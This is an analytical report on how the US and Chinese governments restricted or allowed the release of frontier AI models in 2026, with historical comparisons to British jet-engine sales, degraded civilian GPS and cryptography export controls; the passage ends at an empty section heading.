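The government has not publicly cited loss of control as a reason for limiting Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6. In the closest passage of the Action Plan, the administration acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier AI are poorly understood, which makes the behavior of any particular system hard to predict. It worried that this makes AI difficult to use in defense and other areas where lives are at stake. It proposed a research program on understanding and controlling AI systems but did not suggest withholding models in the meantime. In the plan's introduction, the administration promised to monitor "unforeseen risks", but the risks named in the national security chapter are cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and nuclear ones, and new security vulnerabilities.

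Executive Order 14409 is narrower still, because cyber capability is its only test. It would not cover a model that resisted attempts to shut it down but was poor at hacking. The test still has some bearing on loss of control, since a system that can break into computers is also harder to contain. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in emphasis, from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, in the Biden administration's order, which Trump rescinded, to security against attackers in the new one.

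The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes this to mean that operators must be able to cut a system off as soon as it goes wrong.

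That is close to the opposite of losing control, so the administration had clearly thought about the problem in some form. But the requirement applies only to models that agencies use, so a company could sell the public a model that failed it.

The same memorandum also tells agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to close the gap between the models those staff have and the ones the public has. The White House therefore thought in June 2026 that its national security staff had less advanced models than the public. This is very different from a state withholding a superior model, although the memorandum allows agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products are unsuitable.

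Another passage uses "control" to mean control over suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or significantly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This protects soldiers if a vendor changes its mind during a war. But a developer that noticed its model misbehaving on a military network might have to persuade an official to let it switch the model off.

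Officials must have known about the wider concern. Two days before the directive, Amodei publicly called for mandatory testing in four areas, including loss of control, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Officials may also have discussed loss of control without disclosing it, since the cyber test is classified, the memorandum provides for a classified annex, and the review framework remains unpublished. Still, if they had considered it the main danger on 12 June, it would have been odd to choose a ban that let Anthropic's American staff keep running both models.

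## What China's government has promoted and restricted, and what states with their own models have released

The US Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off two models because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so China's government can act only before a release. Until the autumn of 2026, it mostly encouraged them to publish.

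DeepSeek made open release famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that R1 revealed a smaller Chinese lag than foreigners had assumed, and that it probably surprised many officials in Beijing too. R1 also changed other companies' plans. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the leadership realized after R1 that the company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from hosted access.

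Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 had ranked first on a leaderboard where developers compare web-design code without knowing which model wrote it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still let a company publish such a capable model.

The day after the announcement, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called on countries to encourage open source and sharing, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years. He objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, probably with Washington in mind. But he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and ended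 with a call to keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

Business Standard's *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* describes these as Xi's clearest remarks to date on AI safety. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, knew of no earlier occasion when Xi had specifically mentioned losing control of AI. She doubted this proved that he was worried about AI systems pursuing their own goals. In Chinese policy, "controllability" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Still, Xi had publicly named a danger that American officials did not mention when they restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

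The praise for open source is also weaker evidence than it looks. Webster traces the wording to a national AI plan from 2017, before today's language models existed, and notes that Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014.

### Why Chinese developers give models away

Analysts most often cite a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang add that America's four biggest technology firms invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts together invested less than $40 billion.

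A hosted model uses its developer's chips for every answer, so a company with few chips must choose between serving customers and training its next model. Publishing the weights eases this shortage because customers and foreign cloud companies can run the model on their own chips. Outside programmers also improve the model for free. The company gives up some revenue, but it might not have had enough chips to earn it anyway.

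Trust is another motive. Li said that Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". An American bank that uses a Chinese company's hosted model sends its questions, and perhaps its customers' data, to a supplier it may distrust. If the bank downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, the data can stay there.

Open models may also help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. When a popular model's weights are public, Huawei and other chipmakers can adapt their chips to it. Liang estimates that matching one Nvidia chip still takes four Huawei chips. This motive explains less than the other two, because Moonshot or DeepSeek could give Huawei the weights privately. Publishing the weights mainly adds potential customers for the adapted chips.

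The security argument that Cheung and Wang describe likewise gives China a good reason to have its own models, but it doesn't explain why foreigners should be able to download them. China's ministries, banks and armed forces want weights they can run offline on classified data, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

Foreign influence explains that better. The law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries adopting Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, which Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules". The US government also has few ways to stop this. A January 2025 US rule would have required licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it before it took effect.

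### The state's strategy and the companies'

Moonshot wants customers, fame and investment, while the government wants influence abroad and independence from American suppliers. Publishing weights mostly served both sets of goals in 2025 and early 2026.

But not all Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so the state probably didn't simply order them to. ByteDance keeps its popular Doubao models closed. Alibaba has gone back and forth. It sold Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service, and in January 2026 Chinese media reported a dispute between its engineers, who wanted to publish weights in full, and its managers, who put more emphasis on revenue. Alibaba later kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed too, but Webster reports that it published the weights of its "Max" model again with Qwen 3.8.

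Webster thinks business reasons best explain why Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 closed. Alibaba runs a huge cloud service, so it has the chips to serve many users and can sell them other products. A startup such as Moonshot has less to gain from keeping people on its own servers.

The government's role has been to permit publication. Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not see publishing them as an unacceptable risk. This is persuasive for K3, because Moonshot announced the model 11 days before publishing the weights, which gave officials time to object. It would be less persuasive for a release that surprised them.

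One reason for their calm may be that few people can run such large models well. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to threaten China with a published model, and that the one country with enough, the United States, already has better models. However, attackers can do damage with less computing power. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organizations in 14 countries.

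### From private talks to a draft rule

Ten days before Xi's speech, news broke that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. The Standard's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, described a month of meetings between the Commerce Ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The limits they discussed covered both closed and open models, but might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offenses and restricting who could fund AI startups.

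Two of the sources said that the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, which Washington might use to attack Chinese software. Restricting Chinese exports would not block such an attack. But Mythos and the American limits on it may have convinced officials that a top model was a strategic asset that China should also keep from others.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of controlled exports. It would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licenses for the other 17, according to a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The six include tools that write and disguise malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, and models trained on the state's most sensitive "core data",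 according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

The most important rule for frontier models would require a license to export their core technology, including weights, source code and architecture. It would apply to any model that crosses one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, checked which existing models would qualify.

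| Threshold | What it measures | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in training | Computing power that went into the model | No released model; the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 trillion parameters | Size of the model | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max |
| World top ten at the time of export | Rank in performance, use, safety, training efficiency or another respect | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

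The first two thresholds give different results because many Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's later Qwen4-Max, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 71 billion per token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Qwen4-Max would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 235 trillion tokens, compared with about 7 trillion if all its parameters were active. A threshold based only on training compute could therefore miss the strongest Chinese models for some time.

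Developers can evade the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten threshold is harder to evade but vaguer, since rankings often disagree and a cheap, popular model might qualify on volume of use alone. It is the only one of the three thresholds that depends on what rivals have. A model in the top ten would need a license, but its developer might be free to export it without one a year later, once enough competitors had overtaken it. The ministry similarly promises to take outdated technologies off the list. The draft would therefore restrict a model while it is among the world's best and ease the limits once it loses its lead, as one would expect from a state that values exclusive use.

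### What counts as an export

A developer can make the same model available abroad in several ways, and the draft treats them differently.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or API | No export license |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | License needed, but it can be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | License needed |
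| Publishes new weights | License needed, but it can be automatic |
| Shares weights or research that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry explained these categories in answers that IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprinted. The ministry promised that companies publishing AI technology as open source would usually get clearance as soon as they filed. The draft is therefore much milder than a ban on open weights. Officials would still have a chance to see a powerful model before the public does, and they could presumably stop approving such releases automatically if one worried them.

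Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thought it unclear how the quick procedure would work in practice. Colville also warned that new paperwork could delay or block Chinese developers' efforts to place their best open models with global cloud companies (summarized in Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The automatic license applies only to restricted technologies, so a company could not use it to export anything on the banned list.

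ChinaTalk points out that because the controls exempt public technology, including weights that are already public, a developer can avoid them by publishing a large model before the rule becomes final. This gives companies a reason to hurry, so a rule meant to slow the spread of advanced models could speed it up for a few months.

China's draft is nearly the reverse of the American order from June. The US Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using two hosted models, whereas China would regulate the transfer of models and leave hosted access alone. This suits a government that wants to sell AI services abroad without giving away the underlying technology. It is less suitable for stopping misuse, because a foreign attacker could still open an account, although the Chinese host could watch for suspicious requests and close the account.

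One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of it. This covers deals already under way, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide gives the licensing of model weights as an example. By registering, companies inform the ministry of what is leaving the country, but registration does not count as permission.

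ChinaTalk found no earlier case in which China paired a draft list with such a requirement, and thinks officials wanted better data before deciding what to license. The registration form has a question about exports that don't involve a contract, which may be meant to cover open-source releases. The rule on foreign control would also cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded startup that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had to use their investment powers to undo that deal.

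### Human control and misuse in the ministry's reasons

The ministry said the controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Taken alone, this seems to be official support for the claim that a state would withhold a model it might be unable to control.

But the ministry's examples all concerned misuse, in which the model does what its user wants. It warned that non-state groups or malicious organizations might obtain the technology and use it to attack critical infrastructure, the defense industry or core government systems. The sentence about human control also includes a promise to prevent misuse, so the ministry may have meant little more than keeping dangerous tools away from people who would do harm with them.

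The rule's design also fits concerns about misuse and copying better than concerns about losing control. It would regulate what leaves China, not what Chinese developers run on their own servers. Developers could still offer hosted access without an export license, even though that access could connect the model to millions of users. A license requirement could limit the spread of copies that nobody can recall, but the ministry did not make that argument.

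*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, gives a further reason, citing analysts who wanted to prevent an outflow of core technologies. The rest of the list supports this commercial motive, because it includes methods for making solar cells, where loss of human control is not a concern. Chinese companies have also become increasingly competitive in solar power and biomedicine.

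Elsewhere, the ministry did call for cooperation with other countries against the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control, and it said the list as a whole would guard against technology getting out of control. Xi used the same Chinese word, *shikong*, in July, but the ministry applied it to a list that also covered drugs and solar panels, so officials evidently had a broad idea of control in mind. That idea may include AI systems that ignore their operators, but Announcement 48 is poor evidence that fear of such systems led China to restrict its models.

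### What companies did after the draft

The new registration requirement did not stop open releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published models and licensed them abroad, according to etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). That report relays a post from Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. The post was meant to show that the list would set boundaries without blocking exports. It is probably right about these releases, but they don't show how officials would treat a much more dangerous model.

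Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. This can work better for open weights than teaching a model to refuse, because people who download the weights can train the refusals away, but they have to teach the model any skill it never learned.

The protection is incomplete, though. Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, who considers the method a sensible compromise between cost and effectiveness but says nothing now available can remove all of a model's risk. A model that is good at writing and repairing software will probably be fairly good at breaking it too, even if it wasn't trained to attack. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

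Other developers took similar steps. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become good enough to do real harm. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems. The October draft came too late to have caused this, but the ministry's talks with Z.ai over the summer might have.

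Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November but did not release the weights. It promised to publish smaller versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. It removed material on offensive cyberattacks from the training data but kept the model's defensive skills, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*.

Alibaba may have kept the weights of Qwen4-Max because of official pressure, because it wanted to sell hosted access, as with Qwen 3.6, or both. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, enough to need an export license under the draft, and Alibaba launched it the day after the consultation closed. But the draft was not yet in force and offered automatic licenses to open-source releases, and Moonshot had published a model with similar precautions less than two weeks earlier. The commercial motive is therefore at least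 as good an explanation as official pressure.

### After the consultation

The ministries took comments until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a summary published on 3 December, still described the new list as a proposal, which would leave registration as the only part in force.

In early November, China's state planning agency said it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. On 30 November, the Commerce Ministry announced that exporters of advanced humanoid robots would need licenses from 29 December. In *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said that China was systematically identifying and controlling technologies in which its companies play a key role. Chinese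 companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026. Protecting that lead is a plausible motive for the licenses, though China had less of a lead to protect in frontier AI.

### Will Beijing close its best models?

Many observers expect more restrictions. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in July that China would have to face the fact that "some models will eventually become dangerous", according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote for DigiChina that people predict an end to open releases because rising training costs make selling access more attractive and because stronger models are riskier to publish. She concluded that China wasn't ready to give up open source yet but would probably test models more before release and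 restrict more of what companies could publish.

Chinese scholars have proposed limits on open-source releases. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Basic open-source technology would require only a filing, the most advanced technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would stay closed or nearly so. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. In August, Cheung and Wang thought Beijing was converging on a system of levels like Chen's. The October draft resembles Chen's middle level but is more lenient toward open source.

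Webster argued the same month that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, because the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware and China already monitors its internet closely. He thinks a clampdown is more likely to follow a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or proof that a model had helped someone create a new pathogen. Even then, officials might prefer to remove dangerous knowledge from training data, as Moonshot later did with knowledge of cyberattacks.

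His other argument is that China is behind the United States, so if powerful AI systems start behaving in unexpected ways, American developers will probably find out first. Beijing may think it can watch for this and block its own next release in time. That makes sense only while China is behind, and only if the warning comes before a developer such as Moonshot publishes its model's weights.

In July, Webster's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* in Transpacifica listed two signs of a government clampdown: companies that used to publish their best models start releasing only closed ones, or open models start to include limits the government requires. By late November, something like both had happened. Alibaba had closed its flagship again, and Moonshot and Tencent had cut their models' hacking skills. But Alibaba still planned to publish smaller models, and none of the three companies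 is known to have acted on a government order.

The evidence through early December therefore suggests that China is gradually tightening control over open weights rather than ending their release. Companies grew more careful and the government gained a way to monitor releases, but companies kept releasing strong models. Officials have not yet had to decide whether to allow the release of a Chinese model that is clearly the best in the world. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of these models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged and have paid more attention as the gap has narrowed. If that continues, a Chinese lead might make Beijing less willing to allow open releases.

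### Governments that publish models of their own

In both the United States and China, the state was deciding about models that companies owned. A few smaller countries paid for models themselves, so they are closer to the "government with a better model" in the leading question.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center of the Abu Dhabi government in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), published Falcon 40B in 2023 and soon stopped requiring commercial users to pay royalties. That September it published the much larger Falcon 180B, which led a prominent ranking of open models but was worse than GPT-4, released six months earlier. The Falcon 180B license allowed most commercial uses but required separate permission to sell hosted access to the model, so the state kept some control over who could profit from the weights it had released.

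Two years later, a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42 published K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning. They built its first version on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Cheung and Wang note that Singapore's national AI program also based a recent model on Qwen. These governments could get a useful national model without paying for all of the training, but anyone else could download the same starting model.

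Switzerland's release was more thorough. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing center published Apertus, including its weights, training code and detailed documentation of its data, so outsiders could check how they had made it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, about a thirty-fourth as many as Qwen4-Max. Its developers wanted a transparent public model that worked in many languages, a goal that did not require beating OpenAI.

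None of these governments had the world's best model, which made publishing much easier. Under the release rule set out earlier, a state whose rivals already have better models loses little by giving up exclusive use of its own, reveals few secrets worth copying and adds little to the risk of misuse. It may still gain prestige, skilled researchers and services in its own languages. These three drawbacks would be larger for a government with the world's best model. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a state that kept a model secret for its spies or armed forces would not appear among them.

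## Earlier technologies that states sold, degraded or kept secret

No state is publicly known to have owned the world's best AI model and had to decide what to do with it. But states have held clear leads in other technologies, and much of the record of what they did is now public. Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union, the United States offered the world a deliberately degraded satellite signal, and both countries tried to stop strong cryptography from spreading.

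### Jet engines for the Soviet Union

Britain came out of the Second World War heavily in debt but ahead in jet engines. In 1953 a junior minister, A. R. W. Low, estimated that Britain had been about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in 1946, according to Flight International. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* recounts that Prime Minister Clement Attlee's government was willing to sell any Royal Air Force plane to any country that could pay. In the spring of 1946 Moscow sent an unexpected order for 20 Rolls-Royce engines of two types, the Nene and the smaller Derwent.

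Britain wanted the money, and Moscow threatened that a refusal would damage relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber. The Air Ministry was not worried, because Rolls-Royce had far more powerful engines in development and expected to stay several steps ahead of any customer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be producing copies in as little as three to five years, and exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" Attlee approved the sale despite Bevin's objections.

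According to Hansard (1948), the official record of parliamentary debates, ministers later gave a more bureaucratic reason. They said the Nene had gone onto the "Open" list in the normal way once its development was far enough along, and that refusing a license would have gone against the export policy of the time. The two explanations are compatible, since the rules favored exports and Britain's need for cash and timber gave Attlee little reason to make an exception.

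Rolls-Royce got permission to sell 10 Nene jet engines in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947 (Hansard, 1948). The Soviet Union received all 25 in 1947, along with 30 Derwent engines, for a total of 55.

Soviet designers were then working on a fighter, the MiG-15, that had no suitable engine, according to the RAF Museum's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis*. Low told Parliament that by July 1948 the Soviets had a prototype with a Nene. By October 1949, three years after the first license and at the short end of Bevin's estimate, Soviet squadrons were flying the MiG-15 and factories were making an almost exact copy of the engine. When the Korean War began in 1950, the Soviets had hundreds of MiG-15s and were building more than 200 a month. The F-86 was the only American fighter in Korea that could match them. In November 1951 a British minister confirmed that captured engine parts were copies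 of the Nene and that the Soviets had developed some of the engines to give more thrust (Hansard, 1951).

Duncan Sandys, the minister of supply, said in 1953 that the sale had cut Britain's technical lead by about two years (Hansard, 1953). Sandys and Low were Conservatives describing a Labour government's mistake, so they had a motive to overstate the damage. Another MP countered that the aircraft industry had denied losing any technical secrets, but that is hard to reconcile with the captured engines. The Soviets were also capable engineers. In May 1954 they flew bombers over Red Square with a more advanced type of engine, which they had developed without a British or American one to copy. Two years is therefore believable. The Soviets would probably have built a good jet engine without the sale, but the sale gave them one in time for the Korean War.

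Britain changed its policy quickly, and in February 1949 the government ruled out selling Russia any more jet engines (Hansard, 1949). A few years later, Winston Churchill's cabinet looked for a way to export the Comet, the first jet airliner, without giving away the technology in the newer Avon engine that powered its second generation. For the first 18 months, British technicians would do all scheduled engine maintenance on British territory. Spare engines abroad would stay in buildings that the British owned and supervised. The arrangement resembled hosted access to an AI model, in that the customer could use the engine while the supplier controlled who could take it apart.

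American officials still objected that Communist agents could steal the Avon's secrets. One US diplomat privately admitted that the negotiators were also under pressure from their own aircraft industry, which had no jet airliner yet and would gain time to catch up. The argument ended in 1954, when a series of explosions unrelated to the dispute grounded the Comet and Britain lost its lead.

Soviet engineers needed factories, suitable metals and about three years to mass-produce the Nene, but copying an AI model's weights takes no such effort. Open weights would therefore help a rival faster than the Nene sale did. Hosted access may be less dangerous than the sale was, because a customer who has only a model's answers would have to copy the model by distillation. The sale is also weak evidence that a state would release its best technology to dominate a market, since fifty-five engines could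 not do that and Britain apparently sold them for much smaller gains.

### The satellite signal that the Pentagon made worse

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In response, the Reagan administration promised that civilians everywhere could use the Global Positioning System (GPS) for free once the US military had finished building it.

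A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. A timing error of 100 billionths of a second makes a measured distance wrong by about 30 meters. The satellites sent one signal for everyone and an encrypted one for the military. Engineers had expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 meters, but tests showed that it was accurate to 20 or 30, which might have helped an enemy aim weapons. In March 1990 the Defense Department began adding false variations to the satellites' timing, a policy called Selective Availability. Military receivers had keys to remove the error. The government promised everyone else a horizontal position accurate to within 100 meters 95% of the time.

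This was a two-level release, much like selling Fable 5 to the public and reserving Mythos 5 for approved partners. Within months, it caused problems for the US military. The forces that went to the Gulf in 1990 had too few military receivers and took thousands of civilian ones, so the Pentagon had to turn the errors off to give its own soldiers accurate positions, then turned them back on after the war.

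Civilians then found a way around the errors. All receivers in the same area received nearly the same false timing, so a station at a precisely surveyed spot could calculate the error by comparing its true position with the one GPS gave, then broadcast a correction. Nearby receivers that applied it were accurate to a few meters, better than the military signal alone was supposed to be. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was planning corrections for aircraft, so the government was spending money to remove errors it had added itself. In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended switching the errors off immediately.

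Alternatives to GPS were also appearing. Russia completed its own system, GLONASS, around the end of 1995 and did not degrade the civilian signal. European governments were discussing a system of their own, later named Galileo, partly because they disliked depending on one that a foreign military could degrade at will. Airlines, surveyors, shipping companies and emergency services wanted better accuracy, and American companies wanted to sell them receivers. In March 1996 President Clinton announced that the United States would stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within ten years.

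The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal on the night of 1 May 2000. Clinton said civilian users would get positions up to ten times more accurate. At one reference station in Kentucky, the circle that contained 95% of the position readings shrank from a radius of 45 meters on 1 May to 6.3 meters on 3 May. Clinton also said the military had shown it could deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region. Because it could do that, the Pentagon gave up little by improving the signal for everyone else. In 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal.

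The concession did not prevent rivals, and an earlier one might not have either. China launched the first satellite of its BeiDou system that October, and the European Union approved Galileo in 2002. The United States could still switch off or jam the GPS signal in a crisis, which matters to a government worried about dependence. Even so, free GPS had become the normal choice for receivers worldwide. GPS is perhaps the best historical support for the market argument, because the United States gave the service away, kept the satellites and let its companies sell the equipment.

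Using safeguards to degrade a model reliably is much harder than degrading a satellite signal. GPS accuracy is a single number, which the Pentagon could set where it wanted and check with a receiver at a known location. No developer can cut a model's hacking ability tenfold and leave its programming ability untouched. Correcting the degraded GPS signal only gave people a better position, whereas a successful jailbreak may expose skills that the developer had not fully measured. The GPS restriction lasted ten years partly because building a competing system takes many satellites and billions of dollars. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by only months, so restricting a public model may stop being useful much sooner.

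### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Stanford (2026) compares this to having to meet every phone contact in person before speaking. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps another private to decrypt it.

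One widely used encryption method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. A small example uses the primes 3 and 11. The recipient publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient, who knows the two primes, can work out a private exponent, 7. The recipient then divides 31⁷ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the private exponent, but real keys use products hundreds of digits long, which are extremely hard to factor.

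Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, found all the main ideas first, and the agency kept them secret.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting without a shared secret key is possible | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical method based on prime numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years |
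| Two strangers can agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |

Ellis explained the secrecy in a 1987 internal history. Most scientists want to publish first because their work gains value as it spreads, but cryptography is worth most when adversaries know as little as possible about it. Agencies therefore normally reveal such work only when they gain nothing more by hiding it. GCHQ published the history in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

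By then the Americans had built an industry on the same ideas. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman patented their method, now called RSA after their initials, and founded a company that another firm bought in 1996 for more than $200 million. Britain got no patents and received credit 20 years late. It also seems to have gained little from its head start of several years, because the computers of the early 1970s were slow at these calculations and GCHQ apparently made little use of the methods before others published them.

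Secrecy can last longer, however. In 1974 IBM researchers were designing a cipher that became the US government's standard for encrypting data. They discovered that an attacker could learn about a cipher's key by studying how small differences between messages changed the encrypted results. Code-breakers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew the technique. IBM strengthened its cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the technique secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing it would have weakened the US advantage in cryptography. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered the technique independently and published it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM's discovery. Few people outside intelligence agencies and large companies studied ciphers in the 1970s, which probably explains much of the delay.

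### Weak ciphers for foreigners

Once public researchers had strong cryptography, the United States could no longer keep it secret, so it tried to limit exports. US law treated strong encryption as a munition. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and the FBI worried about criminals whose messages it could not read. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export ordinary software if its keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough that in August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found the key to a message from the export version of the Netscape browser by trying possible values for eight days on spare computing time. Netscape's American customers could get 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

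Companies complained that foreigners would not buy a product with a known weakness. In early 1996 a lobby group for American computer makers estimated that by 2000 the limits could reduce the industry's sales by up to $60 billion a year and eliminate 200,000 jobs. Later that year a National Research Council committee estimated the lost sales at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year. The first figure is more than a hundred times the second. The actual loss was probably between them, because the council's figure was a minimum and the lobbyists wanted the limits removed, but nobody could observe sales that never happened. Governments considering limits on AI exports will receive similar estimates from companies that want to avoid those limits.

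There was better evidence that the export limits were failing. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 cryptographic products from 35 countries outside the United States. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, had already exported its source code legally by printing it in books and scanning the pages abroad. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the limits on publishing encryption source code violated the right to free speech, although the full court later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

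Many websites and browsers kept supporting the weak ciphers after the limits ended so that old software would still work, and fifteen years later this was endangering Americans as well as foreigners. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening request so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The website sent back a 512-bit RSA key, which many browsers accepted because of a programming error. The attacker could factor that key in under half a day with about $100 of rented computing power, then read or change the traffic. More than a quarter of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's own site. Two months later another group published Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method, which affected about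 8% of the million most popular secure sites.

Matching a frontier model takes thousands of chips as well as the right ideas, whereas Ellis and Cocks, like Diffie and Hellman, needed only pencil and paper. A state might therefore protect a finished model for longer than a mathematical method. But far more people could rediscover a training technique now than there were cryptographers in 1970. FREAK is also an imperfect guide to restricted models, because weakening a cipher leaves its own users open to attack, while removing a model's hacking skills mostly just limits what it can do.

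### The cryptography request of December 2026

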